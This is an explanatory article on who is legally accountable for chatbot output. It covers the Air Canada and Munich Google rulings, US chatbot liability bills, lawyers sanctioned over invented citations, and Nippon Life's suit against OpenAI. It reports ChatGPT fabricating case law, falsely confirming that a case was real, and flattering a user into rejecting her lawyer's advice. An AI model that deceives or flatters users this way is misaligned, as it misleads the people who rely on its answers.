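# Accountability for content produced by commercially controlled AI systems

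## Who can be held to account for what an AI system says

Accountability for AI-generated content concerns who must answer for it when an AI system makes a false or harmful statement. Most of these systems are chatbots and search tools that run on large language models. These programs learn from huge collections of text which words tend to follow others, and use this to write replies to requests. A few companies own the leading models, provide them to hundreds of millions of people and can change them at any time.

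Errors in AI-generated text are hard to spot. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies, points out that a database with no matching record returns nothing, while a language model always returns equally fluent text, whether or not any evidence supports it. The review adds that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. These problems raise the questions of who is accountable for an output once someone has relied on it or been harmed by it, and who outside the company can check changes to the system that produced it.

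### The developer, the deployer and the user

Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. The bank rents access to a language model from an AI company and adds its own instructions, price list and logo. A customer asks whether there is a charge for repaying a mortgage early. The chatbot wrongly says it is free, and the customer forwards the answer to a brother with the same mortgage. The AI company is the developer, which trained the model and set its default behaviour. The bank is the deployer, which offers the system to its own customers. The customer is the user. The brother loses money even though he never used the chatbot.

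European law calls the developer the "provider". Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call a bank in this position the "user" and keep "deployer" for firms in between that adapt the model. Their analysis of who knows what still applies despite the different terms. Developers know their model's limits and past failures but not where it will be used. The firms that adapt it often have less technical skill, but they fit it to the setting where harm occurs. Users understand best how a mistake would harm them, but may know nothing of failures found earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues conclude that a law that places every duty on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

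*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes that those who train a model be liable for its basic capabilities, dispositions and known failure modes, and that those who deploy it be liable for the choice of application, the audience, the safeguards and the promises they make about it. In one of its examples, a chatbot raises no flag when a prompt about a school shooting is followed by searches for a particular school's map and for local gun shops, because the designer of the chat interface cut the memory between turns. The paper shifts responsibility to that designer. Responsibility is harder to divide in the bank's case. The wrong answer may have arisen because nobody uploaded a price list or because the model tends to fill gaps, and the bank and the developer each hold only part of the records needed to tell which.

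Users also carry some responsibility. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that a person who asks a model to support a conclusion already reached, then presents the unchecked result as authoritative, is responsible for doing so, although careful prompting cannot make up for a badly designed model. The companies' contracts place much more responsibility on users. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. All six made the user solely responsible for outputs, and none accepted any company liability for them. OpenAI's terms, quoted in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case". A bank with a compliance department can do that, but a customer who asked because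 they did not know the answer mostly cannot. Pandit and colleagues think such terms may be unfair under EU consumer law. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so these terms do not bind the brother.

### Five places where a company can change an answer

People disagree about whether the political left or the political right in the United States has been more violent since 2016. The answer depends partly on whether one counts incidents or deaths, and on whose count one trusts. A company can influence a chatbot's reply to such a question at five points.

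| Where the change happens | How soon replies change | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Usually months, with the next model | A new model name, seldom the data |
| Later training | Hours to weeks | Sometimes a new version number |
| System prompt | Minutes | The text, if the company publishes it |
| Retrieved sources | At once | The links in the reply, not what the system passed over |
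| Output filters | Minutes | A refusal, without the rule behind it |

The first influence on what an AI system says is its training data. If most of that text describes political violence in one way, the model's replies will tend to do the same. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) tested this on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. After further training on political text from Wikipedia, the model changed its position to agree with left-leaning users more often than with right-leaning ones, by 13.1 percentage points. After the same procedure with text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the company xAI's own AI, the difference was 1.2 points in the other direction.

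Other parties can also influence the training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in one open training dataset matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. When the researchers trained an open model further on the scripted news, it gave more favourable replies about China's leaders and institutions. Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than the models in the study did. Researchers can detect such effects afterwards, but they can seldom see what data a commercial model was trained on.

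Later training uses far less text. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, or pairs of answers with the one raters prefer marked, and a deployer can often add its own training. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and named no parties or politicians, but the model's replies moved right or left on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. When the researchers asked for the best case for violent revolution, the left-leaning version argued that redistributing power typically takes violence or a credible threat of it. Training on only 62 practical business and finance questions, much like those the bank might use, also shifted the model's politics. The bank might never notice, because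 scores on a standard mathematics test changed by no more than one percentage point.

Not every kind of later training does this. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on two popular public sets of preferred answers barely changed the stances a model had learned in earlier fine-tuning. The result covers only off-the-shelf data, so it doesn't show what a company could do with preferences it had collected specifically on this question.

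The quickest way to change a model's answers is to edit its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how the newspaper put old system prompts back into Grok, xAI's chatbot, and asked it the same questions under each, including whether the left or the right was more violent. With the prompt of 16 May 2025, Grok declined to choose without neutral statistics. In June it wrote on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, promised a fix. Under the prompt of 6 July, which told it to be politically incorrect, Grok answered that data since 2016 associated the left with more violent incidents. A version for businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers to the newspaper's questions, which suggests that the prompt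 was the cause.

Reporters could run that test because xAI publishes Grok's prompts. Business Today (2025) reported that Musk announced an improved Grok on a Friday and that the new prompt text was public by Sunday evening. It added that nobody outside xAI could tell whether the company had made other changes. Outsiders cannot inspect the prompts of most chatbots.

Many systems also search the web or a document store and write their reply from what they find, so whoever picks the sources can steer the answer. A system that retrieves a count of incidents will answer the question about violence differently from one that retrieves a count of deaths. The best measurements concern disputed territories such as Crimea. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 720 questions about 251 territories and found that the replies moved toward a country's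 claims when the system retrieved that country's state media. Retrieving state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised agreement in 7 of 8 set-ups, but this result is less impressive because the replies were also scored against Wikipedia. The models date from 2024, and the researchers have not yet repeated the test on newer ones.

Retrieval can go wrong even when nobody has chosen the source. In July 2025, xAI explained that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, had searched for what xAI or Musk might have said (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). To correct this, the company added a line to the system prompt.

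Filters, which come last, are separate programs that check the user's message or the draft reply and can block or replace it. A filter rule about political violence could replace any of Grok's three answers with a refusal. All six sets of terms that Pandit and colleagues read mention automated filtering, but none describes how it works.

Deployers, too, may not know which model they are using. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, cite DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat", which has stayed the same since May 2024 while the model behind it moved through several versions. A bank that had built a chatbot on that name would have had a different chatbot without changing anything itself. None of the nine developers they examined published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on offer is the one in its safety documents. Statistical monitoring helps a little. *Log Probability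 Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks, over more than four months, on the probabilities that 189 model connections assigned to a single next word. The checks found 37 suspected changes but could not show what had changed or why, and two of the hosting companies replied that they could not share details.

### Paying, explaining and accepting a challenge

"Accountability" can mean at least three duties. Liability is the duty to pay for harm. Answerability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask. Contestability is the duty to let an affected person or a reader challenge the content and to give them a reasoned decision.

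Scholars often treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the public. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) holds that the forum must be able to request information about what the actor did, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish liability from the other parts of accountability, and describe liability on its own as "punishment without proof".

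A company can meet one of these duties and fail the others. The bank could refund the customer's fee and still be unable to explain the wrong answer, because the developer will not say what changed in the model. The refund also would not give the next customer a way to get the answer corrected. Quiet settlements have the same effect across many cases. *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (Bloomberg Government, 2025), an article by two White & Case lawyers, reports that most US suits over false chatbot statements ended in dismissal or settlement, often before any substantive ruling. By contrast, xAI's statement about Grok 4 explained a fault and published the fix, but it gave nobody a right to dispute the new instructions.

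Even a successful challenge may not lead to payment. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people or institutions made demands of those who build or run AI systems. In one, the facial-recognition company Clearview AI did not comply with fines under European data protection law, and regulators had little power to enforce them because the company has no office or assets in the EU. Across the cases, organisations denied responsibility, played down the harm, kept their systems opaque, or conceded a little and delayed the rest. The study selected well-documented, prominent disputes, so it provides little evidence about complaints that never got that far.

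### Fault, strict liability and immunity

Legal systems assign liability in two main ways. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must show that the defendant fell short of some standard, for instance by acting carelessly or by making a statement they knew was false. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the damage it causes, however careful the maker was.

In English law, liability for false statements depends largely on fault. In a statement on AI harms summarised by the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, says strict liability could cover death, injury and damage to private property from a defective product, which for AI probably means software inside physical goods such as household appliances. It does not cover a bank chatbot's wrong statement about a mortgage fee. Nor is the bank liable for the chatbot as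 it would be for a careless clerk, because a chatbot is not a person. A negligence claim would instead depend on the human decisions in design, testing or deployment that let the error through. Claimants may have a simpler route, because a court would probably treat statements on a business's own website, including its chatbot's, as made by or for that business. Someone who merely passes on text as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. Developers that print a warning under every reply have an interest in being treated this way.

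Many countries also give intermediaries immunity, so a service that carries other people's words is not liable for them in the way their author would be. The United States does this broadly through a statute, Section 230, and the EU does it more narrowly through its privilege for hosts. The usual justification is that a platform cannot read everything its users post, and would delete much lawful speech if it had to pay damages for each falsehood. The injured person can still, in principle, sue whoever wrote the words.

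Generated text fits neither the rules for publishers nor the rules for carriers. Fault in defamation law depends on whether the speaker knew the statement was false or did not take enough care. With a chatbot, usually no employee has seen the sentence before the user reads it, so courts may have to look for fault in how the company designed the model or in its failure to correct an error after a complaint. Immunity for carriers fits badly because there may be no other author to sue. Bloomberg Government notes that US courts distinguish between hosting someone else's content and contributing materially to its creation. Composing a new sentence looks much more like contributing.

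The companies can reply that the user's request prompted the text, and that a chatbot that summarises web pages does some of the work of a search engine, which is protected. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) finds it unclear how such chatbots fit the EU's liability rules for online services. Courts took more than a decade to settle the position of search engines, and the paper predicts a similar wait for chatbots. It also predicts that judges will ask what quality of answer users could reasonably expect, a test that would hold the bank's chatbot to a stricter standard than a general one.

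Legislators have not yet filled the gap. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) coded 409 laws, proposals and policies on false or harmful online information and found duties moving from individual authors to platforms. The instruments that address chatbot text at all tend to do so through general provisions on synthetic content.

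## Businesses and lawyers who passed on a chatbot's errors

### The Air Canada case

Courts have had little legislation on chatbot text, so they have applied older rules to it. The best-known example concerns a deployer, Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that Air Canada offered reduced bereavement fares, and that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's policy, which did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the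 problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", a phrase that later accounts often attribute to Air Canada. It called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

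Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. On carelessness and reliance, the airline argued that the correct policy was on another page of its website. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other. Air Canada also cited its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them.

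The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. The tribunal seems to have made two $10 arithmetic errors, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the reduced cost of the outward flight. By its own figures, the damages should have been $20 higher, at $670.88.

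The decision is a weak precedent and does not bind any court. Five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis in a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, but expected many similar cases. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal therefore did not consider how much care a business must take with a language model that nobody can make fully accurate. It had little evidence beyond the contradiction between the chatbot and the web page. A bank that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and kept the records would have a better defence than Air Canada offered.

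Few courts have taken the question further. Sums as small as Moffatt's rarely justify paying a lawyer, and Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that liability for a chatbot's negligent misstatement may be impractical to litigate in England. The Munich dispute over Google's AI search summaries has brought a similar question to court.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

English lawyers have tried to settle the main points before a case arises. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, consulted on a draft statement in January and February 2026 and published the final text, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), in July. The statement covers unintentional harm. It does not bind judges, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI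 and liability*, 2026).

Moffatt would probably have won in England too, since the Taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot on a business's website as speaking for that business. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) says a business could also be liable if it represented that the chatbot's statements were correct, or if it adopted a particular statement as its own. No English court has yet ruled on whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. Deceit is much harder to prove, because the developer or user must have intended the false output or been reckless about its truth, and must also have intended someone to believe it.

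In its draft, the Taskforce treated defamation as a question of whether an AI company created the defamatory words or only spread words created by others. In the final text, the test is who "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to meet that test if somebody there reviewed the text, or if it uses AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business. Reviewing the output makes a business liable as an editor. But Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that several common defences are unavailable for text that no human has reviewed.

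English courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's fault. Suppose the bank's chatbot would not have given its wrong answer without both a missing price list and a model that tends to fill gaps. Each would be a but-for cause, so the test could cover both companies if both owed the customer a duty and had been careless. The final statement adds a fallback for cases in which several parties breached their duties and contributed to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. Courts would then ask only whether a party materially contributed to the damage, as they already do in some industrial-disease claims.

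Neither test is much use if nobody can reconstruct why the model produced its answer. Enyo Law warns that the steps between input and output may not be recoverable afterwards, and advises considering audit logs and testing records early. A customer is unlikely to have these records. According to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said in March 2026 that it needed to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay. The Taskforce could not change the burden of proof because it was restating the law, not proposing reforms.

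When a third party misuses a chatbot, such as a fraudster using it to write false statements, its developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. When a system causes harm by acting autonomously, the developer or deployer is liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes that a developer's risk of liability grows with what its system can do without human input.

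Even so, the Taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee. The developer of a narrow application will find it harder to argue that a use was unforeseeable. Developers of general models may also struggle to argue that false answers were unforeseeable, since their own terms warn of them, but a claimant would still have to establish a duty of care. The Taskforce also suggested that sending out software updates could support such a duty for an application's developer. In *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law*, A&O Shearman expects this finding to surprise some readers. The finding matters for chatbots because their developers change them so often.

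### Bills on customer-service chatbots

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* calls the Air Canada case a touchstone for lawmakers and reports that several American states have proposed liability for misleading customer-service bots. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (S5668, 2025) is the fullest example. It would stop a business that uses a chatbot in place of a human representative from disclaiming liability for materially misleading or incorrect information that causes a user financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Telling customers that they are talking to a machine would not remove that liability. The business would also have to ensure that the chatbot's answers matched its formal policies and terms of service.

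The bill gives a business 30 days after notice to correct the information and remedy the harm. Air Canada could have fixed the chatbot and refunded Moffatt within that period, and would then have owed nothing more. The bill covers financial loss only for people who used the chatbot, so it would not help the brother in the bank example. It also excludes developers that license their technology to the business. A bank would be responsible for its chatbot's mistakes even if the model had caused them, and could recover money from the developer only through its contract.

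S5668 has made little progress. It reached third reading in March 2025 but went to the Rules Committee in June, according to Plural Policy's *S 5668* (2025). It returned to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in January 2026, according to the tracker PRIA's *Relates to liability for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information*. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025) is the Assembly's version, and its original text exempted organisations with 20 or fewer employees. That bill moved to the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee in March 2026. Both bills lapse at the end of the 2025–2026 session unless the legislature passes them.

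A second New York bill, S7263, covers chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that injured people could sue for their actual losses, and possibly for legal fees if the violation was wilful. S5668 does not expressly let people sue over misleading customer-service answers. The Senate sent S7263 to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

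Illinois legislators have proposed two bills on chatbot liability. The *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (SB3368), which Senator Sue Rezin introduced in February 2026, largely follows the wording of S5668. *HB5044* goes much further. It would make a chatbot provider liable for injury to a user however careful the provider had been, and even if the two had no contract. The developer of a model could therefore be liable to an injured person who had used it only through another company's website.

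### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have acted faster against lawyers, over whom they already have disciplinary powers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit against an airline in New York, two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the decisions after the court questioned them.

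Penalties became heavier in 2025. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had helped produce it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations, and in May a special master (a private lawyer or retired judge appointed to manage part of a case) ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. In July, in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case after concluding that fines were not deterring lawyers from filing citations fabricated by AI. In September, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. It declined to award the other side legal fees, partly because that side's lawyers had not noticed the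 fabrications either.

By November 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions worldwide on AI-invented material in court filings. Many involved people without lawyers, a group whose use of AI is growing. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that found AI-flagged writing in over 18 percent of filings by people representing themselves in the United States. This figure doesn't measure how often AI misled them. *Reviewing the rules on liability for AI harms* (New Law Journal, 2026) reports that in England the Civil Justice Council consulted in 2026 on the use of AI in legal work.

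### An insurer sues OpenAI over a user's filings

The sanctions fall on whoever filed the document. Nippon Life, a US insurer with a Japanese parent, received such filings from an opponent and now wants the developer to pay. Its complaint of 4 March 2026 to a federal court in Chicago describes a dispute with a former policy member, Graciela Dela Torre (Nippon Life, 2026). She had sued over disability benefits, then settled in January 2024 and gave up all further claims. A year later her lawyer told her that the case could not be reopened.

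According to Nippon, Dela Torre uploaded this correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT's answer was yes, so she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case. Nippon counts two lawsuits and more than 60 filings written with ChatGPT, and says they contained a fabricated citation. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) reports that Nippon successfully defended both suits and now seeks to recover its legal costs from OpenAI.

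Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, and helping her abuse the legal process. The inducement claim requires that OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally caused the breach. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. It describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that a program that predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require.

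Nippon replies that the relevant intent belongs to OpenAI, which trained the model, and alleges that the company knew of Dela Torre's chats through its monitoring. It has also cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI described its agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises the model's legal work but denies that the model can give legal advice. Even so, Nippon will have difficulty proving that OpenAI knew about the settlement, because a company can scan chats for safety violations without learning that one user among hundreds of millions has signed one.

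Nippon does not need such proof about the settlement for its licensing claim, but it brought that claim under an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish notes that a 1917 statute banning corporations from providing legal services looks like a better fit, but that Nippon did not plead it. As of 9 October 2026, the parties were still contesting OpenAI's motion to dismiss. The product liability suits over conversations that harmed users raise different questions, because the injured person had dealt with the chatbot directly.

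### Contracts that pass the risk on

Nippon also points out that OpenAI changed its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Such a term places responsibility on the user but does not stop the model from drafting a motion. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* compares 14 contract documents for nine AI coding tools, including the general terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, as they stood in February 2026. Like the chatbots' consumer terms, these contracts make the user responsible for the output, and they generally also transfer to the user any rights the provider has in it.

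The contracts differ mainly in how they divide liability between the company and the user. Replit and Cursor, two coding services, require users to indemnify them, which means covering their losses from certain claims. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. All the documents treat an autonomous agent's work as the user's own use of the service, however many steps the agent took unsupervised. According to the study, people rarely see these obligations in the product itself and may come across them only when they open an account.

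English law may let a business that has compensated a customer seek a contribution from the chatbot's developer. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) notes that this right depends on the business's contract with the developer. Large customers can negotiate better terms, while a small business that signs up online usually takes what the developer offers. Nippon has no contract with OpenAI over Dela Torre's chats, so OpenAI's terms cannot bar Nippon's claims.

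### Whether the last person to handle the text should answer for it

Contracts and court sanctions both tend to make the last human to handle a text responsible for it. This works well enough for lawyers, who sign their filings and owe duties to the court. Checking that a cited decision exists takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of how the model works. Lawyers would have little reason to check anything if judges accepted "the chatbot invented it" as an excuse. The Taskforce similarly says that professionals in general may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model or fail to test its outputs.

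The argument is weaker for people who cannot check the answer independently. Moffatt could compare the chatbot's answer only with another page by the same airline, and could not inspect the system to see which was right. The customer using the bank's chatbot is in the same position. Even in *Lacey*, the lawyers who assembled the final brief did not know that part of it came from an AI tool. They could have checked the citations, but they had no warning that that part needed more checking than a colleague's research usually does.

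Dela Torre's case is less clear. Nippon says she had the correct answer from her own lawyer and rejected it after ChatGPT agreed with her. That makes her more responsible than Moffatt, but it also makes the model's tendency to agree with her part of the cause. She could not have known how readily it agrees with other users, but OpenAI can measure this.

Penalizing the last person to handle a chatbot's output also does little to reduce errors at their source. A $10,000 fine gives one lawyer a strong reason to check the next brief, but only the developer can make the model produce fewer invented cases for all users.

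Under English law, a court can hold more than one person responsible. The Taskforce's final statement confirms that a court can reduce damages for contributory negligence, meaning the injured person's own carelessness. Its example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards that another route would avoid. A court is less likely to reduce damages for a private user than for a business. It could therefore reduce the award to someone who ignored a known error, give full compensation to someone in Moffatt's position, and leave the deployer and the developer to divide the cost under their contract.

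## Google's AI search summaries in the German courts

Google both develops and deploys AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its ordinary search results, so no second company shares the blame for their mistakes. German courts have had to decide whether the summaries are Google's own statements or only a way of showing what other websites contain. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held that two false overviews were Google's own statements. Some press reports date the ruling to 9 June, when the news broke. On 1 June, a court in Berlin treated the same feature as a form of search result.

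### The false claims about two publishers

The claimants were a Munich publishing house with 12 imprints, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines under the GeraMond name. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". On 20 January 2026 a search for the two terms produced an overview that began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, customers ended up with subscriptions they had not knowingly taken out and received demands for money they had already paid, while the company failed to unlock digital content, ignored letters and kept changing its name. The overview ended with advice to be extremely careful.

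A second search, on 26 January, produced a different overview about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold Packages" after telephone calls. Both overviews linked the publishers to two other businesses, and both cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and did not mention the publishers. The AI had apparently confused Verlagshaus24 with a business of a similar name.

The publishers' lawyer complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed to an online form. The publishers resubmitted the complaint there. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that there was therefore nothing left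 to prohibit. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty for breach and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the claims again.

The court issued an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating eight claims about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary. For each future breach, Google could be fined up to €250,000 or its managers detained for up to six months. The publishers had not asked for damages. Google has to pay 80 percent of the court fees and each publisher 10 percent. The order also applies outside Germany, because EU countries recognise one another's judgments.

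The publishers lost on two points. They objected to a statement that they worked with a debt-collection agency, but the court did not think it damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had no evidence that it was false. The court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, because it found no such claim in either overview. This looks like a mistake, since the first overview, as reproduced in the official German text (LG München I, 2026), ends with a warning about a known scheme that does this, in almost the same words.

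### Direct and indirect liability

Under German law, someone whose rights are being infringed can demand that the "Störer", or interferer, stop, and does not have to show fault. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, translates the two kinds of responsibility as direct and indirect interferer liability. A direct interferer causes the harm through its own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false story. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes, and is liable only if it failed in a duty to check.

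Search engines have belonged to the second group since at least 2018, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on lists of links. The court reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page would threaten their existence. A search company also has no relationship with the people who write the pages it lists, so it usually cannot investigate their claims. It therefore has to act only after a specific complaint has made it aware of a violation that is clear at first glance.

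In 2013, the same court had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions because Google's own program generates them, but again only once the company knew of a possible violation.

Google wanted the Munich court to apply these rules to AI Overviews. It argued that the feature automatically displayed other people's information, and that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious violation because Google could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other businesses. Under the rule for search engines, this argument might well have succeeded even though the overviews were false.

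### Why the Munich court held Google directly liable

The court first looked at the form of the text. The overviews about Verlagshaus24 answered the query with "Yes" instead of listing pages, grouped the accusations under headings that none of the sources used, and in one case advised readers what to do. The court held that Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI and was the only party able to influence its algorithms.

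The court gave more weight to the fact that the overviews made claims that appeared in none of the sources. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other two businesses. A search engine that only listed pages would hardly have shown the law firm's article as the leading evidence against a company the article never mentions.

The publishers had no claim against the websites, which had never made the accusations. So if Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a falsehood that takes some investigation to recognise. This argument is strong, but it applies only to claims the AI adds. When an overview accurately repeats a defamatory web page, the victim can still take action against whoever wrote the page.

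Google also argued at the hearing that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered with the press-law rule that a publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. The overviews also made sense by themselves and did not indicate that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. It did not say how far a prominent warning would have helped Google.

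On the need to protect search engines, the court pointed out that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, because search result links already make the mass of information manageable. Vetrugno considers this the sharpest part of the reasoning, since search engines received special treatment because they were indispensable.

Google could not rely on the host privilege in the EU's Digital Services Act either. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content that its users store with it, provided it does not know of the content and removes it promptly once it does. The privilege did not apply because Google had composed the overviews itself. Article 6 also allows courts to order even a genuine host to end an infringement, so the privilege would matter more if a claimant sought damages. The Act's separate duties for very large platforms played no part in the case.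 The EU's AI Act allowed the publishers to complain to a regulator but gave them no legal claim, although the court borrowed the AI Act's term "provider" to describe Google.

Munich Regional Court I then weighed the publishers' reputation against freedom of expression, which Google can invoke as a company. The court classed the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, and German law protects even unreasonable opinions. But this opinion rested on a false connection between the publishers and other businesses. The court also gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. It regarded the service as mainly a commercial activity and only secondarily a contribution to public debate.

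Several other accusations were statements of fact, such as the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries. Because these were damaging, Google had to show they were true. It submitted customer reviews that complained of poor service, name changes and subscriptions that were paid for but not delivered. The court did not accept anonymous reviews as evidence that the complaints were justified. It therefore prohibited some claims that Google had failed to support, without finding independent proof that they were false.

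### The Berlin ruling on perfume imitations

In the Berlin case, a company from a perfume and cosmetics group claimed trademark infringement and unfair competition over Google's AI answers. When users asked Google for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins, or cheap imitations of well-known perfumes), its AI named the original brands alongside similar products and linked to the sellers. It did this in both AI Overviews and AI Mode, a separate part of the search engine where users can ask follow-up questions. LG Berlin II (2026) rejected both claims.

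A company infringes an EU trademark only if it controls the use of the mark and makes the mark part of its own commercial communication. The Berlin court found that Google did neither. In its view, a reasonably attentive user understands, even without a disclaimer, that Google has merely created a new format for search results. The court also held that Google had no decisive influence on the content, which depended on what other websites had published and how well it matched the query. The perfume company had produced no evidence that the AI favoured Google's advertisers.

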